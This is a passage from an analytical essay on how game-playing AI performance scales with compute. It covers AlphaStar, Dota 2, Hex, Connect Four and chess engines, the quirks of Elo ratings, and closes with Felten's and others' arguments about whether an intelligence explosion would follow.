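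Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / 568 )

so one MMR point is worth about half an Elo point.

| Race | MMR after learning from human games only | MMR after 44 days in the league | Games won in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 18 of 30 |

AlphaStar's final ratings were higher than those of 99.8% of ranked players. They were based on only 30 games for each race, which by the formula implies a margin of error of roughly 250 to 300 points.

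Before league training, AlphaStar had learned from 971,000 human games and was stronger than 84% of players. Human games also kept it from settling too early on a narrow set of strategies. In the simplified tests, a program trained without human data reached a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for one that used it throughout. The strongest standard opponent built into the game was rated 603. AlphaStar's 44 days of league training therefore don't account for all of its final skill.

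Fast clicking doesn't explain AlphaStar's ratings. DeepMind limited the program to 22 actions in any five seconds, and a professional player approved the restrictions. In simplified tests, halving the limit lowered AlphaStar's rating by only 4 points, while removing the limit lowered it by 148. The researchers suggest that without a limit, the program may learn more about controlling its units precisely and less about varied strategies.

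In December 2018, an earlier version that could act more often and see more of the map at once than the final version beat two professional players 5–0 each, using one race on one map. A prototype with a restricted camera view then lost a game to one of them. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) presents the final version as the first program to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game.

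AlphaStar's opponents in the anonymous games usually met it only once and did not know they were playing a program. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show how well it would do against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

### Whether the curves had flattened

AlphaStar was still improving late in its training, but more slowly than before. DeepMind tested it after 27 days, when it was in the top 0.5% of players, which corresponds to an MMR of at least about 5,530. Its average MMR across the three races had started at about 3,700, so it had gained at least about 70 points per day. In the last 17 days it gained at most about 520 points, or about 30 per day.

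The gain per day would also fall if the rating rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Since the hardware stayed the same, total league compute grew by a factor of 1.6 between the two tests. A gain of 520 MMR points over that range would be about 1,200 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. The true figure may be much lower, because the researchers had to stop the 27-day test while the rating was still rising, after players discovered they were facing AlphaStar. The margin of error is also large because there were so few games. Self-play inflation cannot explain these results, though, because the games were against opponents outside the league.

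The original Dota 2 program had levelled off, but Rerun became stronger with the same network design, so neither the game nor the size of the network explains the plateau. OpenAI stopped Rerun because it had met the goal of reproducing the original's performance. Rerun's rating was still rising, and OpenAI had yet to make some planned changes to the training settings, including a further cut in the learning rate. Similar cuts had ended a plateau in KataGo.

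The skill curves for Dota 2 and StarCraft II rest on very few training runs. OpenAI completed two large Dota 2 runs, and AlphaStar's ratings come from one league with three main agents. OpenAI also repeated its small baseline run four times, and the ratings usually differed by only about 2 TrueSkill points, or 60 Elo points, but those runs covered only early training. Neither project trained a range of network sizes to find the highest skill achievable with each amount of compute.

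Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, later did this for one-on-one Dota 2. They trained networks from 8 to 4,096 units wide, on between 13.6 billion and 82.6 billion steps of play. Instead of a rating, they measured what they call intrinsic performance, I, which is the least training compute that any of their network sizes needs to reach the same result. They found that it approximately follows

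I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^a + (E_c/E)^b

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of steps of play, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. If the network is small, the first term is large and more play brings little improvement. If there has been little play, the second term is large and a bigger network brings little improvement.

Hilton and colleagues calculated from the fitted constants that the best network size for one-on-one Dota grows as compute to the power of about 0.76. With ten times the compute, the best network would be about 5.8 times as large and would train on about 1.7 times as much play. The exponent is higher than the 0.62 in Connect Four and the 0.43 in Craftax, but Hilton and colleagues consider it uncertain, partly because they did not train separately for each compute budget.

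The measure expresses skill as the compute needed to reach it, so the compute frontier is straight by definition. The fit therefore shows that Dota 2 has a regular trade-off between network size and amount of play, but it can't show how many more games a program wins with ten times the compute, or whether that gain shrinks as compute grows.

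## How much of the straight line comes from the Elo scale

A chart of Elo against the logarithm of compute has a logarithm on both axes, because Elo is the logarithm of playing strength. Many different curves look nearly straight on such a chart, especially over a short range. The straight lines in Hex, Connect Four and Pentago might therefore reflect the rating scale more than the games. We can test this with invented contests simple enough for us to calculate exactly how compute affects the result.

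### Random numbers, coins and dice

Jones describes one such contest and credits it to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and whoever has the highest number wins. Suppose player 1 draws C₁ numbers and player 2 draws C₂. Each of the C₁ + C₂ numbers is equally likely to be the highest, and C₁ of them belong to player 1, so

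probability that player 1 wins = C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with compute in place of playing strength. The compute exponent is therefore 1, and Elo rises by 400 points with each tenfold increase in compute. The distribution of the random numbers makes no difference as long as ties are impossible.

Jones suggests that Hex might work in a similar way, with each program having a pool of strategies proportional to its compute and the better strategy winning, though he says the resemblance could be a coincidence. The measured slopes don't match this model closely. Neumann and Gros point out that the Hex results imply an exponent of about 1.3, while their own exponent for Connect Four and Pentago is 0.55. The model can fit these slopes if the number of strategies grows as a power of compute rather than in direct proportion to it. Ten times the compute would then give a Hex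 program about 19 times as many strategies, and a Connect Four program only 3.5 times as many. But the model doesn't explain why the two games should differ.

Other contests don't produce a straight line. Suppose each player tosses one coin per unit of compute, and the player with more heads wins. If ties count as half a win, a player with six coins scores 83% against a player with three, a lead of about 270 Elo points. A player with 24 coins scores 98% against one with 12, a lead of about 650. Luck averages out over many tosses, so each doubling gains more than the last and the Elo curve bends upwards.

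The curve can also level off. If the players roll a 100-sided die and compare their highest rolls, a player with 20 rolls still scores about 67% against a player with 10. But with 2,000 rolls against 1,000, both players almost certainly roll a 100 and tie. Perfect play limits ratings in the same way that the highest number on the die limits the rolls.

### What makes the line straight

Two assumptions are enough to produce a straight line. The first is that ratings are additive, meaning that A's lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. The second is that the expected score between two programs depends only on the ratio of their compute.

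Let g(x) be the rating lead of a program with x times its opponent's compute. Take three programs with compute C, xC and xyC. The lead of the largest over the smallest is g(xy), and it must equal the sum of the two leads in between:

g(xy) = g(x) + g(y)

If more compute never hurts, the only solutions are multiples of the logarithm:

g(x) = s · log₁₀ x

On a straight line, the rating rises by s points for each tenfold increase in compute. This implies that a player with twice the compute of its opponent has the same expected score at every level, which game results could disprove.

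In chess, the gain from each doubling of compute shrinks. On the first doubling tested, Houdini scored about 85% against a copy with half the compute, but on the last it scored only about 61%. These scores come from direct matches, so a different rating formula would not make them equal.

The suspicion about the scale is still partly right, because data that look straight often fit other curves equally well. Jones also fitted a smooth S-shaped curve, which has no completely straight section, to his Hex frontiers, and it matched them as well as a straight climb between two flat stretches did. He chose the straight version because its numbers were easier to interpret.

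### Points without a fixed unit

Elo has an arbitrary zero, and its unit doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of skill. A rating difference describes the odds of winning one particular kind of contest. A player who wins two thirds of its games against another leads by 120 points. If the two play best-of-three matches instead, and we rate the match results, the stronger player wins 74% of the matches and leads by about 180 points, even though neither player has improved.

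Adding luck has the opposite effect. Neumann and Gros kept the randomness in their programs' moves low because more of it would have reduced the rating differences. The slope therefore depends partly on the game's rules and the test conditions, so the steeper line in Hex doesn't show that extra compute helps more there than in Connect Four.

Draws change the value of a point within a single game. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, reports that about 95% of games between top players in correspondence chess end in draws. These players can spend days on a move, and most events allow them to use chess engines. Suppose the better player always wins twice as many games as it loses:

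| Share of games drawn | Better player's score | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.7% | 120 |
| 50% | 58.3% | 58 |
| 95% | 50.8% | 6 |

Glickman designed a different rating system, which the International Correspondence Chess Federation adopted in 2023. It gives each possible result a weight, and the probability of a result is its weight divided by the sum of all three. Leaving out the advantage of playing White, the weights are

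win: e^θ₁

loss: e^θ₂

draw: e^(β₀ + (1 + β₁)(θ₁ + θ₂)/2)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the players' strengths and β₀ and β₁ are constants fitted to the results. If β₁ is positive, stronger players draw more often. The ratio of wins to losses depends only on the difference between θ₁ and θ₂. If a program's θ rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, its Elo curve would still flatten as draws became more common.

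Ratings also change with the choice of opponents. In *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a chess-playing neural network, the best program leads the next by 425 Elo points when ratings come only from games against a weakened version of Stockfish, but by 243 when they come from all 64,746 games in the study. The best program's rating against Stockfish implies a score of about 99.7%, so it depends on the few games the program didn't win. The Stockfish ratings also place one program below two others that it beat in direct matches, with scores of 57.5% and 56.1%.

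The gaps in strength between weakened versions of Stockfish may not match the gaps in their nominal ratings either. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) notes that Stockfish's developers calibrated these settings with much longer thinking times than the 10 milliseconds per move used in the paper's experiments.

### Games where leads don't add up

The derivation of the straight line assumed that ratings are additive. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the exact condition for this. If p_ij is the probability that player i beats player j, then for every three players

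log(p_ij / p_ji) + log(p_jk / p_kj) + log(p_ki / p_ik) = 0

The contest of random numbers meets this condition. If three players have compute of 4, 2 and 1, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the first over the second, 2 to 1 for the second over the third, and 4 to 1 for the first over the third, so log 2 + log 2 − log 4 = 0.

Elo ratings cannot predict who wins at rock-paper-scissors. If rock, paper and scissors play one another equally often, all three get the same rating. Adding a second copy of scissors puts rock about 90 points above scissors and 180 above paper, even though paper beats rock every time. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that copies of a weak opponent can inflate a program's rating in this way.

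Two versions of AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen, beat one another in a cycle. The AlphaGo version with a value network, which estimates who is winning, won 70% of its games against the version with a policity network, which suggests moves. The policy version beat Zen every time, but Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. The Elo ratings favoured the wrong program in two of the three pairings.

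Elo ratings can fail even without cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, argue that real games are mostly transitive (better players beat worse ones) but not additive. In one of their examples, player 1 narrowly beats players 2 and 3, while player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. If player 1 wins 55% of its games against each of the others and player 2 wins 95% against player 3, Elo puts player 2 about 77 points above player 1 and predicts that player 2 will win 61% of the games between them, but player 2 wins only 45%.

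To describe such results, Bertrand and colleagues give each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. The log-odds of player 1 beating player 2 are then

v₁ · v₂ · (u₁ − u₂)

A more consistent player more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. Leela Chess Zero's tournament results suggest low consistency, since it rarely lost to strong engines but beat weak ones less often than its rivals did. If consistency increased with compute, an Elo curve could bend upwards even if each doubling of compute added the same amount of strength u.

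Bertrand and colleagues found a fully transitive order in human chess games when they kept only pairs of players who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft II looked less transitive, even with more than 200 games per pair. Tang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Oliveira and colleagues, which found that the Bradley-Terry model fitted the results of about 200 chess programs poorly.

Cycles may be more common at some levels of skill than at others. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares the set of possible strategies to a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. Few strategies are extremely bad or extremely good, so the top is widest in the middle.

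"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Each player first places stones on its own half of the board in a code that tells the other which strategy it is following. The two then play out a result fixed in advance for that pair of strategies. With 180 points on each half, the order of the stones can carry about 1,000 bits, enough to identify 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

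Nobody would play like this in a real game, so Czarnecki and colleagues also tested ordinary programs. They built about 1,000 programs for each of several games, mostly by varying how far the programs searched, and found that cycles were most common at middling skill. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) found the same pattern in over a billion human games. Cycles were most common at ratings between about 1,300 and 1,700, where most players are.

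By this account, Elo should become more reliable near the top of a compute curve, but the cycle among KataGo, its adversary and human amateurs is a reason not to rely on this. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateurs, and the amateurs beat the adversary. If skill came in strict levels, with every player beating everyone on the levels below, all three would have to be on the same level.

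Jones's second set of Hex ratings suggests how much these problems affect a measured slope. He worried that cycles might have shaped his curves, so he also rated every program using only its games against one top program, about 64,000 games for each. The frontiers were noisier but had a similar shape, and the slope was 600 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 510 in the original ratings. If ratings were perfectly additive, the two slopes would differ only because of noise. The second set was very noisy, since the weakest programs on the larger boards would hardly ever beat the top program. The straight climb therefore doesn't seem to come from cycles, but its slope could be off by a fifth.

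Gaps this large also depend on the curve that converts rating leads into expected scores. Suppose a program with twice the compute wins two thirds of its games against the original. After ten doublings, Elo's curve predicts that the weaker program wins about one game in 1,000, while the normal curve used by TrueSkill predicts about one in 120,000. The two curves agree closely for leads of one or two doublings.

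### The same programs on different scales

Neumann and Gros measured their fully trained Connect Four programs on several scales. They varied network size, but the same calculations apply to compute. In the next table, 100% is the network size at which their fitted line reaches perfect play, and the other figures are calculated from the exponent of 0.88.

| Network size | Elo relative to perfect play | Playing strength γ (perfect = 100) | Score against a perfect solver | Score against the 10% network |
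|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −704 | 1.7 | 2% | 12% |
| 3.2% | −528 | 4.8 | 5% | 27% |
| 10% | −352 | 13 | 12% | 50% |
| 32% | −176 | 36 | 27% | 73% |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 50% | 88% |

Elo rises by 176 points at every step. Against the 10% network, the score follows an S-shaped curve, with the largest gains in the middle and a smaller one at the end. Against the perfect solver, each step adds more to the score than the one before until the programs play perfectly, and then the score stops rising. The same programs' progress therefore seems to slow down when measured against the network and speed up when measured against the solver.

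Playing strength grows as a power law, almost in proportion to network size. It grows more slowly than compute in Connect Four, which would look like diminishing returns on linear axes, and faster than compute in Hex, which would look like accelerating returns. But the dividing line between the two, an exponent of 1, is arbitrary, because rating best-of-three matches instead of single games would raise the exponent in both games.

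The Connect Four programs hardly improve at all when measured by their errors. Neumann and Gros generated positions by playing random moves, then used the perfect solver to find the best moves and the result of each position. They compared these answers with the networks' predictions, made without any search. As the networks grew, their errors in predicting the result changed very little, falling slightly and then rising. The networks' choice of moves improved but stayed far from perfect, and the smaller networks did worse than a uniform guess among the legal moves.

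Yet the largest of these programs were within about 10 Elo points of perfect play. The difference arises partly because the programs search before they move, which can correct a network's mistakes. The positions also came from random play, so they may not be the ones that decide real games. The error measure also counts only the fastest win as correct, although a slower win is worth just as much in the ratings.

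In chess, Kenneth Regan's rough formula connects errors to ratings more directly. It sets a rating at 3,550 minus a penalty proportional to the average error. If a program is rated 1,950 and every tenfold increase in compute halves its average error, its rating would rise to 2,750, then 3,150, then 3,350, with gains of 800, 400 and 200 points. The Elo curve flattens even though the error falls by the same proportion each time. For Elo to rise steadily, the error would have to fall by a fixed amount each time, and the gains would stop at 3,550, when the error reached zero.

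Some findings hold on any scale that keeps the programs in the same order. KataGo matched ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the GPU time, and in Hex, ten times as much training cut the search needed for the same strength by a factor of about fifteen. Both findings compare the compute needed to reach equal strength, so they don't depend on the size of a rating point. The ceilings in Hex and Connect Four also remain, because a program that already plays perfectly cannot improve its results against any fixed perfect player.

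Claims that skill is rising quickly or slowly, or that returns are steeper in one game than in another, depend on the scale. Direct matches can test the narrower claim that each doubling of compute brings the same advantage. For Houdini, the advantage shrank with successive doublings, even when draws were excluded.

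## What a fixed advantage costs in compute

A slope also shows how much extra compute a program needs for a given rating lead. If a program gains s Elo points from each tenfold increase in compute, a lead of L points takes

compute ratio = 10^(L/s)

The next table applies this formula to several slopes. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The table's ratios are calculated from the formula, and nobody has measured most of them directly.

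| Source of the slope | Elo per tenfold | Compute for a 100-point lead | Compute for a 400-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, training | 510 | 1.6× | 6× |
| Chess programs from 1957 to 2019 | 242 | 2.6× | 45× |
| Connect Four and Pentago, training | 220 | 2.8× | 66× |
| Komodo 9.3, last doubling of time | 169 | 3.9× | 230× |
| Stockfish 8, from 45 to 90 seconds | 46.5 | 140× | 400 million× |

The last ratio is very unreliable. It assumes that each of nearly 29 doublings would add the same 14 points that one doubling added in a short match. Within that match's margin of error, the ratio could also be about 1,000, or no amount of compute might be enough.

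When each doubling of compute adds fewer points than the last, the compute needed for a given lead depends on where the weaker side starts. In Strangmüller's tests, Komodo gained its first 400 points with about 9 times as much thinking time, but its last 400 took about 37 times as much. The next 400 would take 230 times as much if each further doubling added 51 points, as the last one did, and about 700,000 times as much under Laskos's rule of thumb that each doubling adds about 90% as much as the one before. The S-shaped curve that a TalkChess contributor fitted to the same results levels off less than 100 points above the last result, so if that curve is right, no amount of thinking time would add another 400.

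### Five fields over several decades

The slope of 242 comes from a historical comparison of many programs. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing power in chess, Go and three fields of economic importance. (Neil Thompson works at MIT and is not the Ken Thompson who built Belle.)

| Field | Measure of performance | Change with 10× compute | Observations | Variation explained by compute |
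|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 | 31 | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 | 104 | 49% |
| Weather | Error in temperature forecasts three days ahead | −0.33 °F | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match between predicted and real structure, from 0 to 100 | +6.7 | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration | BP's success rate in exploratory offshore drilling | +43 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

The chess ratings come from games against people until 2006 and from the World Computer Chess Championship after that. Deep Blue's developers had used a similar figure to plan their machine, 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed.

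Thompson and colleagues conclude that steady progress in these fields requires exponential growth in compute. The US weather agency NOAA, for example, increased its computing power nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. Such growth was affordable because computation kept getting cheaper under Moore's law, the long trend of chips holding more transistors. If that trend ends, costs will rise as fast as compute does, and Thompson's team expects progress in many fields to slow.

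The paper contrasts this pattern with the power laws that economists usually assume. In chess and Go, the contrast comes from the rating scale. Elo is already logarithmic, so a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in compute means that playing strength follows a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.6. The paper's own power law for chess uses the logarithm of the Elo rating and has an exponent of 0.05. That exponent means little, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would change it without changing any predicted game result.

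Temperature errors and protein scores are not logarithms, but a straight line and a power law fit them about equally well. The straight line explains 94% of the variation in three-day forecasts and the power law 92%, compared with 87% and 88% for protein folding. The straight line for weather also can't continue indefinitely, because the error can't fall below zero. The average error was 3.0 °F in 2017, so if it fell by a third of a degree with each tenfold increase in compute, it would reach zero after nine more such increases.

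### How much of the progress came from compute

Compute and performance both rose for decades in all five fields, and any two quantities that rise steadily will be correlated. Thompson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the changes from one observation to the next. The slope for Go fell only slightly, to 209 points, but the slope for chess fell to 93, with a margin of error of about 108. They describe the relationship as statistically significant in every field, but the chess result is not significant at the usual 5% level. Analyzing changes is a demanding test, since programmers may need years to make full use of a faster machine.

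Thompson and colleagues base their claim that compute causes the improvement mainly on experiments. NOAA, for example, tests whether a faster computer would help by letting a forecast run for longer than it normally could. In chess, matches between copies of one program with different amounts of compute show that more compute improves play. But these experiments don't show that compute caused all of the historical gain, because software was improving too. Chess programs gained about 38 points a year while their compute grew by 38% a year, and a regression on compute alone attributes much of the gain from better software to compute. Thompson and colleagues partly accept this, since they count the algorithms needed to use the extra compute as part of its contribution. They also measure compute in chess by positions searched per second, which depends on the program as well as the machine.

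Protein folding shows how large this effect can be. Of about 200 papers the researchers checked, only five gave enough information to estimate compute. The five systems they describe include both versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, which used new methods as well as more compute. Thompson and colleagues separately analyzed Rosetta@home, which ran the same method with different amounts of compute. The paper's text gives gains of 3% to 8% per tenfold increase, but the coefficients in its table are 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the table is right, ten times the compute added less than one point out of 100, compared with 6.7 points across the five systems.

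The oil figure is the hardest to interpret. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four companies but had usable data only for BP. They estimate that BP's success rate with a fixed amount of compute fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easier sites ran out. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. The estimates imply that over those 21 years, compute raised the success rate by about 230 percentage points while harder sites lowered it by about 290. A success rate can't rise or fall by more than 100 points, so the analysis has probably not separated the two trends correctly.

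Even if progress requires exponential growth in compute, the progress may be worth the price. An average offshore well costs about $650 million, so avoiding a few dry ones could pay for a very large computer. In chess, hardware costs peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997 and then fell, while the programs kept getting stronger.

### Kasparov's level on a 1994 home computer

Better software can reduce the compute needed for a given level of play. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. He limited how many positions Stockfish 8 could search and played 10,000 matches between slower and faster versions, with some older engines included to calibrate the ratings. He then used old benchmark results to work out which processors could have searched at each speed.

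Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on a 2019 computer. When slowed to 68 million instructions per second, its rating fell to 2,850, roughly the same as Kasparov's. A 486 home computer from 1994 could run about 70 million instructions per second. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had 30 processors and 480 specialised chess chips. Hippke calls this gap a hardware overhang, meaning that existing computers could have done much more with better software. He estimates it at about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

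The experiment did not reproduce the memory limits of an old computer. In a comment on *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke says he gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486. Engines use memory to store positions they have already examined. According to *Useful data*, cutting this memory from 64 megabytes to 1 lowered Stockfish 15.1's rating by about 48 Elo points at 60 seconds per game, and cutting it from 256 megabytes to 1 lowered the rating by 95 points in games four times as long. The loss on a 486 would probably be smaller, because a slow computer examines fewer positions and needs less space to store them. A loss of that size would change the date by much less than the ten years Hippke found.

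The advantage of modern software gets smaller on very slow computers, where no program can do much. Slow hardware also weakens neural networks more than conventional engines. Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on old processors, and some of its larger networks might not run on them.

### Old engines on new computers

Hippke estimated how well new software would have played on old computers, but old software might also play much better on new ones. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) offered a prize of up to $10,000 for an experiment that tested both. He wanted to separate general improvements in software from changes that help only because computers have become faster. A programmer in 1995 had no reason to optimise an engine for a computer a thousand times as fast as any available.

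Christiano proposed two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on its original hardware, and the experimenter finds the least compute the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old engine needs to match it. Suppose, as in his example, that the new engine needs 1% of the old hardware's compute, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the modern hardware's compute. The software has then improved by a factor of 100 at the task the old engine was built for, and the remaining factor of 100 comes from adapting to faster computers.

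He also wanted to account for knowledge that developers could only have gained with large modern computers, for example by having engines play huge numbers of test games. The same concern applies to the 1994 estimate. A 486 could have run Stockfish 8, but programmers at the time might not have had enough compute to develop it.

Before running new experiments, Hippke guessed in the comments that software accounted for about 70% of the progress in ratings and compute for 30%. He based this on a gain of 700 points from software over about eight years and 375 points from faster computers. But he also assumed that each doubling of compute added 70 points and that compute had grown 400-fold, which would give about 600 points from compute and a nearly even split.

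Hippke then tried the second match in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). He and Christiano had both favoured a 1997 version of the engine Fritz, but Hippke could not connect it to modern testing software. He tried Rebel 6 instead, but it lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish, a result too one-sided to measure the difference. He then used Stockfish 3 (2013), which needed about 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13 (2021) to match it. Over the same eight years, processors costing less than $1,000 became about 8 times as fast.

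With 8 times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on the CCRL list, but 30% of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's inflated self-play ratings. Hippke therefore credits compute with 30% to 50% of the gain. Comparing the two factors directly avoids having to choose a rating list. The factor of 32 is five doublings and compute's factor of 8 is three, so compute contributed three of the eight doublings, or 38%.

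All of these games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke did not run the first of Christiano's matches with these two engines. So the experiment can't show how much of the 32-fold improvement came from adapting to faster computers.

Measurements in *Useful data* suggest that newer versions of Stockfish save more compute the deeper they search. From the starting position, Stockfish 10 examined about 7 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 20, 21 times as many to reach 30, and 338 times as many to reach 49. These figures come from a single position, and newer versions skip more moves, so two versions searching to the same depth may not play equally well.

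The extra time needed for equal strength also grows as games get longer. Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as long as Stockfish 17 when the newer engine had 10 seconds per game, and about 16 times as long when it had 60 seconds, though the second figure is extrapolated from tests that stopped at 8 times. With equal time and balanced openings, Stockfish 17's lead fell from 108 Elo points in the shorter games to 72 in the longer ones. The smaller lead took more extra time to overcome because each doubling of time added fewer points in longer games. Stockfish 17 may be better adapted to long searches, or Stockfish 14 may gain less from them.

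Software continues to improve. Stockfish reports that version 18, from January 2026, gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17.

### Staying ahead of a rival and reaching a fixed level

To keep a fixed lead, a player has to increase its compute in proportion to its rival's. At 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 400-point lead over a rival with 10 units takes 450 units. When the rival reaches 100 units, the same lead takes 4,500. The ratio is still 45, but the leader now needs 4,400 more units than its rival instead of 440. An 800-point lead would take about 2,000 times the rival's compute and raise the expected score only from 91% to 99%.

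To hold a fixed advantage over a rival with the same software, a leader needs some multiple of the rival's compute. Cheaper hardware doesn't reduce this multiple if the rival can buy it too, and neither does better software if both sides use it, as they can with an open-source engine. In chess, the multiple rises as both sides gain compute, because each doubling adds fewer rating points. A leader with better software than its rival can hold the same advantage with much less compute. Stockfish 17, for example, is stronger than Stockfish 14 with the same thinking time.

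Reaching a fixed level of skill, by contrast, gets cheaper over time. In Hippke's comparison, processors became 8 times as fast for a similar price, while software cut the compute needed by a factor of 32. Together, these cut the cost of a given level of play by a factor of about 250 in eight years. Hippke measured the saving at the newer engine's level, so the reduction may have been smaller at the older engine's level. In Go, KataGo reached ELF OpenGo's level with about a fiftieth of the GPU time.

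Weather forecasting has no opponent, so a forecast of a given accuracy gets cheaper to produce as computers and models improve. Making forecasts more accurate still takes more compute or better models. Oil exploration has no direct opponent either, but it gets harder as companies use up the easier sites, so even keeping the same success rate can take more compute every year.

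## The argument from chess to limits on machine intelligence, and the replies

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used the history of chess programs to dispute this in a series of posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy in January 2018. The first post, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, argues that machine intelligence won't literally grow to infinity, because hardly anything in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The second, *Singularity Skepticism 2*, makes the argument from chess.

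### Felten's argument

Felten starts with the inputs to computer chess, which grew exponentially. Computers became exponentially faster, and by his account chess algorithms improved at a similar rate. Over the same period of more than 30 years, the Elo ratings of the best programs rose along a nearly straight line. He then asks what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that exponential growth in a machine's intelligence brought only linear growth in its performance as a designer. Intelligence I would then grow over time according to

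dI/dt = k · log I

where k is a constant. A thousandfold increase in intelligence, from 1,000 units to 1 million, would only double the speed of improvement. After a time T, intelligence would be roughly proportional to T · log T, which is barely faster than linear growth, so there would be no explosion.

Felten finds it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns too, but he doesn't claim to know this. He calls it a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how much more a computer can achieve with more resources. He thinks people who predict an intelligence explosion have to show why machine design would be different. The philosopher David Thorstad argues similarly in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that predictions of rapid self-improvement rest on assumptions about growth that nobody has adequately supported.

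Some of Felten's readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in skill, and he replied in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agrees that one could replace Elo with its exponential, which he calls ExpElo and which is the same as playing strength γ. Both scales predict the same results, and he points out that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one this way. He prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes that are each 200 points wide.

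The commenter Sami Liedes replied that we can only rank players by skill, so any number assigned to them is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess, but said other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images a recognition system gets wrong.

Elo may not be the right measure for this argument, even if it is the natural measure of chess skill. An intelligence explosion depends on how quickly a machine can improve its successor, and the chess federation didn't design its rating classes to measure that.

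### How the choice of scale decides the answer

Let C stand for the compute that a machine can use, counting better software as extra compute. If C grows at a speed proportional to the machine's Elo rating, we get Felten's equation, dC/dt = k · log C. If it grows at a speed proportional to playing strength, the equation becomes

dC/dt = k · C^α

and the result depends on the compute exponent α. When α is below 1, C eventually grows as a power of time, t^(1/(1−α)). When α is exactly 1, C grows exponentially. When α is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and C becomes infinite at a finite date. (In reality, some resource would run out first.)

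In the next table, every machine starts with 10 units of compute and at first adds 10 units a year.

| What the speed of improvement is proportional to | Growth after 3 years | Growth after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of compute | 5× | 20× |
| Compute to the power 0.6, as in the history of chess | 7× | 56× |
| Compute | 20× | 22,000× |
| Compute to the power 1.275, as in Hex | 570× | infinite after 3.6 years |

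The first two rows could describe the same chess programs on different scales. Neither gives an explosion, so Felten's conclusion seems to hold for both Elo and playing strength when we rate single games. If we rated best-of-seven matches instead, the playing-strength exponent for closely matched programs would roughly double, from 0.6 to about 1.3, and the equation would predict an explosion. But changing the length of a match doesn't make a machine better at designing its successor. Chess results show how often one program beats another, and we can't determine from them which scale to put into the equation.

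Other skeptics use equations in which improvement stops altogether. In an example from Ramez Naam's *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an AI can make its next version only 19% more intelligent, and the gains then shrink until its intelligence has roughly doubled in total. Naam concludes that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty of creating intelligence grows almost in proportion to the intelligence created.

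In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes an even more pessimistic model, the "intelligence fizzle", though he himself expects an explosion. An AI that puts work w into improving itself gains log w. If it reinvests the gain, it gets log(w + log w), and so on. With w at 1,000 and logarithms to base 10, the first gain is 3 and the second is 3.001, and after that almost nothing changes. Growth stalls because the second gain replaces the first, whereas in Felten's equation each improvement adds to all the earlier ones, so growth is slow but never stops. "Logarithmic returns" can therefore mean either slow growth or no growth, even before any dispute about scales.

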